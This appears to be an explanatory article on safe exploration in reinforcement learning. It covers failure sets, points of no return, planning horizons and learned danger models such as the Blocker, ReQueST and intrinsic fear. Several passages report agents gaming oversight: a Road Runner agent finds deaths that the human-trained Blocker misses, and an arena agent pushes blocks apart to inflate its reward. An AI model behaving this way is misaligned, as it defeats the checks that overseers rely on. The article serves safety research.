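# Anticipating low-reward states before an agent enters them

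## Bad states, points of no return and how far ahead to look

An agent that anticipates low-reward states recognises a bad outcome before its own actions cause it. This is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act from the results of its actions. At each step the agent observes a state, which for a car might be its speed and the distance to whatever is ahead. It then chooses an action, such as braking, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because the designer multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The value function gives the discounted total reward that the agent can expect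 from a given state if it keeps to its policy.

An agent that starts with no data assigns a low value to a state only after visiting it and receiving low rewards. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) point out that without prior knowledge, an agent that explores at random has to visit an undesirable state before anyone can label it undesirable. In a video game, the agent loses some points this way. In their helicopter-hovering task, it crashes, and an exploration rule that occasionally picks a random action can cause repeated crashes. A single crash also doesn't teach the agent enough, because in the simplest algorithms it lowers the estimated value of only the last move before the crash. The agent has to come the same way again for the low estimate to spread back one more step.

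Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They noted that under common exploration rules, an agent either acts at random or assumes that untried actions are good, so it makes no attempt to avoid danger. Yet danger is often easy to foresee. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

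Engineers often deal with the problem by hard-coding a safe response. A learning helicopter, for instance, switches to a fixed climb routine whenever it gets too near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid. They described several alternatives. An agent can optimise its worst case instead of its average, start from an expert's demonstrations, or do most of its exploring in a simulator. It can explore freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, or limit itself to actions from which a trusted policy could recover, such as a dive that leaves room to pull out. It can also ask a person, but people cannot answer thousands of questions or respond in a split second, so the agent has to judge which actions to ask about. Many of these methods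 require foresight, because somebody or something has to know that the region is recoverable, that the dive leaves enough room, or that this is the moment to ask.

Foresight comes down to two questions: what will happen if the agent does this, and is that bad?

A model-based design handles the two questions separately. It uses a dynamics model, a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. (When the input is camera images or text rather than quantities such as speed, this is usually called a world model.) The agent feeds each prediction back in as the next input to get a predicted path, then checks that path for bad states before it moves. The number of steps it predicts is its horizon. A direct danger model combines the two questions. It is a learned function that takes a state, or a state and an action, and returns a risk score without predicting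 the states in between.

If the questions are kept apart, a model can learn how a car responds to its brakes from uneventful driving, and a designer can then specify that hitting a wall is bad, even though the car has never hit one. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) start from this idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They argue that engineers often know which states count as violations, but that algorithms without a dynamics model typically can't use that knowledge and must run into some violations first. The drawback of a dynamics model is that errors compound, because a slightly wrong prediction goes back into the model as input. A direct danger model avoids this problem and runs faster, but its training data must show which situations ended badly, using either the agent's own experience or someone else's.

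### Marking what counts as bad

Both designs need a definition of a bad state, and the easiest one to use is based on the reward, which is already available. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues used this approach in a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel brings more power and more reward, but it also causes humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. They defined any step with a reward below −1 as fatal, so nobody has to describe the damage.

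Reward is a poor early sign of trouble, though. In the turbine benchmark by Hans and colleagues, suppose fuel is at 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, and humming is at 4. The step into this state earns about 3.0, while the optimal policy averages 1.166. Even if the fuel is then cut as fast as the controls allow, humming rises to 7.2 and then to 12.2, and the second of those steps earns about −2.9. Keeping the fuel up ends worse. The turbine is therefore two steps from a fatal transition that no action can prevent, even though its current reward is more than twice the optimal average. Hans and colleagues say their benchmark is difficult because many states look safe by their current reward when a fatal transition is already unavoidable.

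Judging states by total reward over time, instead of immediate reward, creates a different problem, because gains can offset harm. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for safe exploration, with the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose a trip earns 10 and a collision costs 50. Careful driving completes one trip an hour without collisions, earning 10. Reckless driving completes three trips an hour, each with a one-in-ten chance of a collision, and earns 3 × (10 − 5) = 15 on average. An agent that avoids low totals will therefore avoid careful driving. It will also avoid things that are merely slow, such as a long wait at a level crossing.

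The obvious remedy is to raise the fine, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that no formula gives the right fine for a desired level of safety before training starts. If the fine is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. They recommend constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer keeps safety costs separate from reward and sets a limit on them. For the car, the designer would choose an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm adjust the fine until the agent meets that rate.

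A limit on average cost is still weaker than a ban on entering unsafe states. In the constrained setting, costs usually add up over time, as rewards do. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) contrasts this with a requirement that the system stay out of unsafe states at every step up to a chosen safety horizon, which a sum of costs cannot express. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, add that expected cost does not show whether the current action is moving the system towards a violation, and that it provides less signal as violations become rarer. For example, a taxi fleet can be well within its yearly collision limit while one of its cars is about to crash.

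Thomas and colleagues use a failure set, which contains the states that the designer has marked as unacceptable. Their examples are a robot colliding rapidly with itself or its surroundings, a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient whose blood glucose spikes. They assume that the agent can query a function to check whether any state, visited or not, is in the set. Reward then measures only the task, and a high reward cannot make up for a failure such as a crash.

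Everything outside the failure set counts as acceptable, so an agent whose designer forgot to include breaking the vase will go through it if that is the quickest route. Ray and colleagues address a related objection, that writing down constraints only moves the problem of stating what people want from one function to another. They reply that human feedback can teach an agent constraints as well as rewards, and that prohibitions transfer better between tasks. A rule against striking people still applies when the product being assembled changes, while a reward for assembling the old product is of little use for the new one. Their reply is convincing for harms that everyone can name, but less so for the power grid, where nobody has yet thought of the failure.

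Ray and colleagues reject irreversibility as a general definition of a bad state, because forbidding everything the agent cannot undo would rule out good actions as well as bad ones. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats an irreversible change, such as breaking a glass, as harmful only if it leads to less rewarding states. Low reward is an adequate criterion where mistakes do little damage and happen often enough to learn from, but a labelled failure set remains the better choice for crashes, injuries and deleted databases.

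### States that are already lost

An alarm that goes off only once the agent is in a failure state is too late to prevent the failure. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h with a large wall 2 metres ahead. The vehicle has not yet collided, but neither steering nor braking can prevent the collision. Such a state is called irrecoverable because it leads to failure whatever the agent does. More formally, if F is the set of failure states and T is the dynamics, so that s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), then a state s is irrecoverable if s is not in F and every sequence of actions a_0, a_1, a_2, … from s_0 = s reaches some s_t in F.

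A state from which failure is unavoidable has several names. The robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* uses the term in its title and covers both fixed and moving obstacles. Hans and colleagues call such a state "supercritical". *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses the opposite term, "viable", for a state from which some policy stays out of the failure set forever.

In *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023), a person specifies only the failure set, and the dynamics determine which other states are irrecoverable and which allow the agent to stay safe indefinitely. Identifying the irrecoverable states is harder. LaValle writes that planners have no practical way to tell accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision, and uses the example of a small aeroplane flying into a cave of branching corridors to show how odd the region's shape can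 be. If the plane has no way out, every state inside the cave is irrecoverable, as is every state outside from which the plane cannot avoid flying in, and many of these states are far from any rock.

Whether a state is recoverable can also depend on the policy. Hao and colleagues define a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy permanently avoids violations. A skid that a rally driver could correct is recoverable in the strict sense, but it lies outside the feasible set of a policy that has never learned to countersteer. A danger score learned from one policy's record may therefore overstate the danger a better policy would face. In random environments, requiring failure to be certain is too strict a test. Thomas and colleagues outline a definition for these environments in which a state is p-irrecoverable if even the best policy ends in the failure set with probability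 at least p.

How far ahead must an agent look to recognise a lost state? Thomas and colleagues answer with an assumption. There is a number H* such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of H* actions enters the failure set within those H* steps. Given perfect predictions that far ahead, an agent can then sort the states outside the failure set by simulation alone. If every action sequence fails within H* steps, the state is lost; if even one sequence stays clear for H* steps, it is not. (H* also determines how heavy a penalty a planner must attach to failure.)

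The assumption excludes cases where failure is unavoidable but takes a long time to arrive. It suits falling robots and speeding cars, where failure comes quickly. It fits the aeroplane in the cave less well, because the pilot might fly through the corridors for a long time before hitting anything, and H* would have to cover the longest such flight.

H* is a property of the environment and is usually unknown, whereas someone chooses the horizon in a working system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a horizon of N steps, within which a backup policy must return the system to a region known to be safe. N affects how much computation each action takes and how many actions the system refuses.

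### The braking car

Suppose a car drives straight at a wall, can brake at 5 m/s², and makes a decision every 0.5 s. The failure set is contact with the wall. A car that brakes from speed v with deceleration b stops after v/b seconds and travels v²/(2b) metres in that time. At 10 m/s, this car needs 2 s, or 4 steps, and 10 m to stop, so any position less than 10 m from the wall is irrecoverable at this speed.

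If the wall is 9 m away, braking at full force delays the collision longest. The car then covers 4.4 m in one step, 7.5 m in two and 9.4 m in three, so it hits the wall during the third step. If the wall is 9.9 m away, the car hits it during the fourth. From any irrecoverable state at 10 m/s, the car crashes by the end of the fourth step, so H* is 4.

The warning has to come before the car reaches the point of no return, 10 m from the wall. At 14 m the car can still stop, but holding speed for one more half-second step uses up 5 m and leaves only 9 m, which is too short. The agent should therefore refuse to hold speed at 14 m, while the car is still safe and more than a second from a collision. To find this out by prediction, the agent must predict one step for the action under review and up to four more for what follows.

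| Speed | Stopping distance | Stopping time | Steps of 0.5 s | Refuse "hold speed" below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 2 s | 4 | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 4 s | 8 | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 6 s | 12 | 105 m |

Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while stopping time, and with it H*, grows in proportion to speed. A horizon that suits city traffic is therefore too short for a fast road. Suppose an agent with a horizon of 4 steps is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall 35 m ahead. It simulates full braking and finds that after 4 steps the car has covered 30 m without touching anything. However, the car is still moving at 10 m/s and needs 10 m to stop, with only 5 m left. An agent that checks its predictions only for contact will accept this state. This is a miss, meaning a dangerous situation that passed as safe. A wet road also requires a longer horizon. If the braking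 power is halved, the car at 10 m/s needs 20 m and 8 steps to stop, even though the wall and the failure set are the same.

Trial and error works badly in this example. At 10 m/s, the low value must spread back through four steps before it reaches a state where braking still helps, and at 20 m/s through eight. The simplest algorithms need at least one more crash for each of those steps, and in practice several, because they must learn that braking also fails from each lost state.

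Braking problems are useful tests because the right answer can be calculated and compared with the learned one. Hao and colleagues tested a learned risk function on an emergency-braking problem, and its contour followed the true boundary over most of the state space. The policy they trained with it stayed feasible from every state they evaluated and performed 1.05 percent worse than the optimum on average. These results are encouraging, but the boundary in this problem is simple.

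No formula gives the stopping distance for software agents, but Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent built on a language model, rebuilt the situation at intermediate steps of each run, and restarted the agent from those steps a total of 15,576 times. They defined the point of no return as the earliest step from which the chance of success stays low for the rest of the run, with the upper confidence bound never above 15 percent. All 47 runs had one. This definition is looser than the one for the car, because failure here means an unsolved task and "no return" is relative to how this agent usually behaves. They also had four leading language models read the full transcripts and mark the first mistake, and 43 of the 162 marks, about a quarter, fell after the point of no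 return.

People watching such agents have the same timing problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, includes 60 cases in which someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. In 54 of them, the agent was one of the more autonomous kind, and the user regained control only when the consequential actions were already under way or finished.

### What could tell an agent about a state it has never visited

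A stated rule is the most direct source of information about which states are bad. A rule such as "contact with a wall is a failure" applies to every wall, including those the agent has never seen. From the rule alone, the agent can tell whether a state is bad, but not which actions lead there.

Similarity to known states is a second source. García and Fernández give their agent a memory of the states it has experienced. A new state counts as known if it lies within a set distance of a state in the memory. Otherwise it counts as unknown and gets the maximum risk. This is cautious but crude, because harmless unfamiliar states get the same risk as dangerous ones. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) also uses distance to limit where an action can lead. If an action led to a certain place from a nearby state, the same action from the current state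 must lead somewhere within a circle around that place. The circle's radius is the distance between the two states times a known constant. All such methods depend on the measure of distance, and García and Fernández concede that the ordinary straight-line measure is unsuitable for many problems. Similarity is also a better guide to the next step than to the eventual outcome. For the braking car at 10 m/s, a wall 10.1 m away and a wall 9.9 m away are almost the same state, and the car's next position is almost the same in both, but it stops short of the first wall and hits the second.

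An agent can learn from other people instead of from its own experience, using the book about tigers, a record of past accidents, an expert's demonstrations or a supervisor who answers questions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They also rely on similarity, assuming that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the agent can, over time, avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

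The remaining source is prediction from learned dynamics. A car that has only braked gently at low speed has still produced data on how braking reduces speed. A dynamics model fitted to that data can predict the car's motion as it brakes from 10 m/s in front of a wall, and the agent can then apply the stated rule to the last predicted state. How far the model stays accurate beyond the speeds in its data is uncertain in each case, and the agent cannot resolve that uncertainty by further analysis of the same data.

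Without any of these, foresight is impossible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and neither can be undone. If the outcomes were swapped, everything the agent had observed before choosing would be the same, so it would make the same choice and get the opposite result.

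## Learning what is dangerous without entering it

To learn about dangers that no stated rule covers, an agent needs examples that somebody has labelled as dangerous. Collecting these examples without the agent having accidents of its own requires human labour, simulation or accidents that have already happened to others.

### Blocking the action just before the accident

One option is to let the agent attempt dangerous things and stop it every time. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) did this with three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. For the first four and a half hours of training, the game ran slowly and a person watched every frame. When the agent chose an action that the person considered catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and permanently replaced the person.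 The Blocker is a direct danger model whose training data contain attempted catastrophes but, ideally, no completed ones.

Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers labeled certain outcomes catastrophic, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The agent with oversight caused no catastrophes in either game and still learned to play well, whereas an agent without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each. Penalizing catastrophes without blocking them did not reduce their rate to zero. In Pong, this seemed to be due to forgetting, since even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

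The method failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level. An agent that dies at the right moment gets to repeat that level, which earns it more points than moving on to the second, so it gains by finding ways to die that the Blocker misses. After 16 million frames it found one, by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The Blocker had probably seen nothing similar in training. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame but did not stop. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005.

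The cost in labour is easy to calculate. If a person needs t seconds to check one observation, the Blocker needs N examples of catastrophes, and the person sees ρ observations for every catastrophe, the total time is

C = t × ρ × N.

For Pong, collecting 120 examples took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, a little over four hours. This was quick because a new agent often attempts catastrophes. Collecting examples by watching an agent takes longer as the agent becomes safer. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose from 166 to about 100,000, and the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated that it would take at least a year.

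Blocking also requires that a safe action still exists when the supervisor notices the problem. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that could still be avoided at that point. A supervisor who reacts when the braking car is 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s can't prevent the crash, and labels collected at that moment don't show which earlier action was the mistake.

Supervision of this kind is still laborious. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robots that learn in the real world, notes that existing systems generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It proposes giving these jobs to a second learning agent, with human takeover as a fallback. Classifiers trained on the agent's own failures need no such supervisor, but the agent has to fail first to provide the training data.

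### A few remembered examples

Labeling would take less work if the danger model needed fewer labels. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, take their idea from young animals, which pick up fears from their parents without being harmed themselves. They gave a neural network with an external memory 38 three-step image sequences in which an agent approaches danger, and 38 in which it does something else. While the agent learns, the network compares its latest three observations with the sequences in memory. If their similarity to the dangerous sequences passes a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward.

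In the test environment, Sidewalk, the agent has to walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the street ends the episode but carries no penalty. Without the fear signal, episodes lasted 115 steps on average out of a possible 150. With it, they lasted 129 steps at a threshold of 0.25 and 135 at 0.60, but only 108 at 0.95, where only a close match to the remembered danger counts. An earlier version that stored single images did much worse, at 61 steps, because its fear signal never switched off completely and the agent did best by ending the episode quickly.

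Seventy-six short sequences is very little data, but these results are weak evidence that the agent learned to avoid danger, because an agent can also make its episodes longer by wandering far from the street. Average task reward was 0.001 at best, while methods that start from a known good policy reach about 0.77, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would stay safe while doing something useful. Making the examples also involved some danger, because Sanchez and colleagues steered a simulated agent towards the street. For a real robot, somebody would have to record the approach to each hazard at least once.

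### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

With a dynamics model, an agent can learn what is dangerous without attempting it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which generates hypothetical behaviour for a person to judge before the agent acts.

The first step is to collect trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, from random behaviour or from people acting safely. A generative model trained on these trajectories can produce plausible starting states and predict what follows from each action. If the observations are images, a network first compresses each one into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and the model predicts latent states instead of images.

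The second step is to search for a trajectory τ that is worth showing to the person. ReQueST looks for the τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here J(τ) measures how informative the trajectory would be, p(τ) is its probability according to the generative model, and λ sets how much realism counts. The method uses four versions of J and produces a separate trajectory for each. In a car-racing game, they led to quite different driving:

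| What the trajectory maximises | Reason for showing it | Result in the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the reward | The answer is likely to change the model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | The model may be wrong about what is good | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Predicted reward with the sign reversed | Unsafe states are otherwise rare in the data | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
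| Difference from trajectories already labelled | The data should cover many situations | The car stands still |

In the third step, the person labels each transition as good, neutral or unsafe, and these labels are used to train a reward model, which predicts how the person would judge a transition. The model is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data, and the disagreement between them measures its uncertainty. Each label has a fixed reward. In a navigation test, the rewards were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, so a transition with an 80 percent chance of being neutral and a 20 percent chance of being unsafe scores −2.

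The system then uses the improved reward model to search for new trajectories, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent then chooses actions by planning. It uses the dynamics model to predict where different action sequences lead, adds up the predicted rewards for each, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again.

High-reward trajectories proved useful early in the navigation test. The reward model had been trained on neutral states at the lower left of a map and good ones further up and to the right, and it predicted even higher rewards beyond those. ReQueST therefore showed the simulated user positions in the far corner, beyond the goal, and the user marked them as neutral. An agent deployed before this correction would have gone past the goal. In the racing game, removing the low-reward trajectories hurt performance more than removing any other type.

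The same navigation task tested how well each method dealt with unsafe states. The map contained a goal and a trap. During training the agent started in the corner far from the trap, but in the final test it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100 percent of unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods could get feedback only on states that an agent had visited during training. They learned of no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. A chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows that ReQueST succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time, so its agent sometimes avoided the trap without reaching the goal.

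In this test, Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics of the navigation task by hand, and a program simulated the user. Each question consisted of a single transition, and because λ was 0, that transition could jump from the starting corner to anywhere on the map, including the trap. The test therefore shows that the search finds a hazard when the system can display any state, but not that a learned model could have generated the trap state.

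The racing game is a better test of that because the model had to learn the dynamics from images. With λ at 0, the trajectories became too strange to judge, and ReQueST worked best when every step had to follow the model's predictions. Its agent reached a reward of nearly 1,700, while those of the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. But the training data came from random driving, which can itself enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues reply that a dynamics model can serve many later tasks, so the harm from those visits is spread over all of them. That is reasonable when the harm is minor, as when a car drives onto grass, but not when it is as severe as driving off a cliff.

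### The same method with real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST in a first-person 3D arena. The agent has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours, with instructions to go everywhere but not fall. Their 160 hours produced 15,000 trajectories for the dynamics model. Labelling the imagined behaviour took only 10 more hours and produced 700 reward sketches, which are curves drawn with the mouse to show how well the agent is doing at each moment of a short clip. The contractors were instructed to drop the curve to its minimum as soon as the agent came too close to the edge.

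ReQueST caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard agent without a dynamics model, and all of its training falls were contractors' mistakes. The standard agent had to fall more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. However, it eventually ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

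Rahtz and colleagues also removed every trajectory with a safety violation from the contractors' data, retrained the dynamics model and collected new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. This is the most convincing result for the approach, because neither the agent nor its dynamics model had encountered a fall. It worked because people could recognise danger before a fall. The model only had to depict an agent near an edge, which was in its data, and people knew that edges are dangerous.

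Some hazards give no such warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, a situation that becomes unsafe the moment the gripper opens. They suggest that the model might learn from dropped plastic cups instead, which makes sense, though they didn't test it. The person must also be able to recognise the danger. In a second version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed them apart to get a permanently high reward, while ReQueST learned to collect apples, with some violations. A person can easily see an agent pushing blocks, but more capable systems may find ways of tampering that nobody notices.

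The model's image quality was another limit. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. If the blocks were not visible in the first frame, the model put them in arbitrary places. Contractors were instructed to draw 0, the same value as for an empty view, whenever a clip was too blurred to understand. A hazard that the model can render only as a blur therefore gets a neutral label.

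The model's pictures were also too inaccurate for the team to check whether the finished agent was safe by running it inside the model for whole episodes. Instead, they chose settings for the reward model by trying agents in the actual arena, which would defeat the purpose if the falls were real. Planning was also slow. An episode that lasts about 15 seconds took 15 minutes on 50 machines.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) also trains a reward model on human feedback about imagined behaviour. It names ReQueST as the closest earlier method, but contrasts its approach with ReQueST's continual cycle of new trajectories, feedback and retraining.

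### Teaching a model what failure looks like

Video models have improved greatly since 2022, but a sharper picture can still show the wrong outcome. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used world models to predict the results of robot actions that had failed when carried out. On 484 such failures in simulation, a model with further training on its official data gave about 80 percent a success score above 0.5. If ReQueST relied on a model with this bias, it might show a person a firm grip where the real robot would drop the cup, and the person would label the action as good.

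This happens partly because a robot's records usually contain only one action for each situation. Xu and colleagues prove that a predictor can fit such records equally well if it ignores the action. To fix this, they take a successful demonstration, change the actions from a certain moment on, for instance by loosening the grip, and carry out the new sequence to see what happens. Training on these variations cut the 80 percent to between 30 and 43 percent across four training runs. In tests on a physical arm, the model depicted 10 out of 30 failures as successes, down from 27.

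The improvement came with more false alarms, which are successful actions that the model predicts will fail. They rose from 31 to 38 percent in the main simulation test. The improvement also carried over unevenly to other tasks. In one group of tasks that the variations didn't cover, the retrained model still predicted failure for 99 percent of successful actions, so its low rate of optimism there didn't show that it could tell failures from successes. Training required making the robot fail on purpose. The physical training set included 90 failed attempts with a cup, and deliberate failures like these would be unacceptable if the robot were handling a patient.

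A simulator can supply examples of failure without breaking anything real. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) first measured how well five existing world models predict the movement of objects in a simulated test that included failed grasps. The best model's error was only 10.4 percent lower than the error from repeating the first frame, and two models did worse than that baseline. The researchers then built a set of about 62,000 simulated attempts by shifting, turning or mistiming successful grasps. Training on these attempts with a focus on the points of contact reduced one model's error by 28.2 percent, and by 35 percent for objects that were not in that training. It also made predicted videos of real failures somewhat closer to the recordings. But the same training increased another model's error in predicting object movement by about a fifth.

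Developers can also use a video model to look for unsafe behaviour before a robot acts. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used the company's Veo model to search for situations in which robot policies break safety constraints. The team checked the system against more than 1,600 real-world trials of eight policy versions on five tasks. Such a simulator can reduce the number of risky trials, but the team needed many real trials to establish how far they could trust its predictions.

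*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) uses recorded failures to generate videos of new ones. It takes the robot's movements from a recorded failure, places them in a scene from a successful recording and uses a world model to generate the video. In one example, a robot that held on to a reel of electronic parts in the original recording drops it on the table in the generated video. The generated failure isn't always the intended one, so reviewers label each clip by what it shows. A detector trained on real recordings found 28 of 36 real failures and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 faultless runs. With 75 generated clips added to its training data, it found 33 of the failures and raised no false alarms.

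Thirty-six failures are too few to establish a reliable miss rate, and the detector only had to recognise failures in progress, which is easier than foreseeing them. The method also needs real failures to start from. In 35 of the 80 real recordings that Santhosh and colleagues collected, the robot missed, dropped or let slip a reel, all before the model could show the same thing happening elsewhere.

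## Training a classifier to warn of imminent catastrophe

An agent that has already had accidents can use them as training data. The simplest design is to train a classifier, a model that sorts states into categories, to recognise the moments just before an accident. Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016) proposed a version called intrinsic fear in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. It should keep an agent from repeating the same catastrophe, which ordinary agents do surprisingly often, but it does not prevent the first one.

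### Why agents repeat their accidents

Lipton and colleagues studied deep Q-network agents. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one. It stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains the network on random samples from that buffer.

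A simpler agent keeps its estimates in a table, with one entry for each state and action. The entry for driving off a cliff then stays low forever, because only another drive off the cliff can change it. A neural network computes all its estimates from the same weights, so training on one state shifts the estimates for others. Early on, the agent has many accidents, which fill the buffer, and it learns to avoid them. Its new experience then contains no accidents, and the old ones eventually drop out of the buffer. Even if the buffer keeps everything, accidents become a vanishing share of the samples. With few or no accidents left to train on, the low estimates can drift upwards until the agent has another accident.

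Lipton and colleagues built a very small game, Adventure Seeker, in which a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, but a player who goes past either end falls off. The solution is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. A deep Q-network finds this policy quickly. With more training, it collapses into always moving right, since higher positions have always brought more reward in its recent data. The agent keeps falling at a constant rate, however long it trains.

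Some forgetting seems to come with the way neural networks learn. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that a learner does not forget if it updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference. Networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, forgot in every setting the researchers tested, even when the data came from an unchanging source. Networks often learned fastest with a moderate amount of forgetting, so designers can't simply try to eliminate it.

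The problem persists in algorithms designed for safety. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated robot arm on a series of tasks, such as turning a tap and pressing a button, with a coffee mug that it must not tip over. They used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits expected safety violations each time it updates the policy. Violations shot up when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug was the same. They also shot up when the arm returned to the button after already learning that task. Unfamiliar movements could explain the first rise, but the second looks much more like forgetting.

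Coursey and colleagues also tried a method that subtracts safety costs from the reward and discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It avoided the spikes, but the arm completed only 14 percent of its tasks, compared with 85 percent under CPO. For future work, they suggest replaying safety-critical states during training. Lipton and colleagues had already tried something similar. They sampled catastrophes more often when training the deep Q-network, found no improvement, and concluded that the agent also needs a warning zone around each catastrophe.

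### The danger model

Intrinsic fear adds a danger model, a second neural network that estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. The designers only need to be able to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened.

The classifier learns from the agent's own history. Whenever an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm adds the last k states before it to a list of danger states and the episode's earlier states to a list of safe states, where k is called the fear radius. If the episode was shorter than k steps, all its states go on the danger list. The algorithm never deletes anything from these lists, so states from an early accident remain available after the replay buffer has discarded them.

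After each step, the algorithm updates the danger model on a small batch, half from the danger list with the label 1 and half from the safe list with the label 0. The even split prevents the forgetting described above, because danger states make up half of every batch however rare accidents have become. It also inflates the scores. Suppose 1 percent of all listed states are danger states, but among states of a certain kind the figure is 10 percent. A perfectly trained classifier would give states of that kind a score of about 0.92. The score is therefore useful as an alarm but not as an estimate of the actual chance of an accident.

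The score then goes into the training of the deep Q-network. Normally, after an action a takes the agent from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the best estimate available from the next state. With intrinsic fear, it moves Q(s, a) towards

y = r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − λ d(s′),

where d(s′) is the danger score of the next state and λ, the fear factor, sets how much fear counts. If s′ is itself a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so a danger score of only 0.1 takes off 4 points, more than the agent could earn in four steps at the very top of the hill. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a parent who scolds a child for running with a knife. The child can change its behaviour without having to stab anyone.

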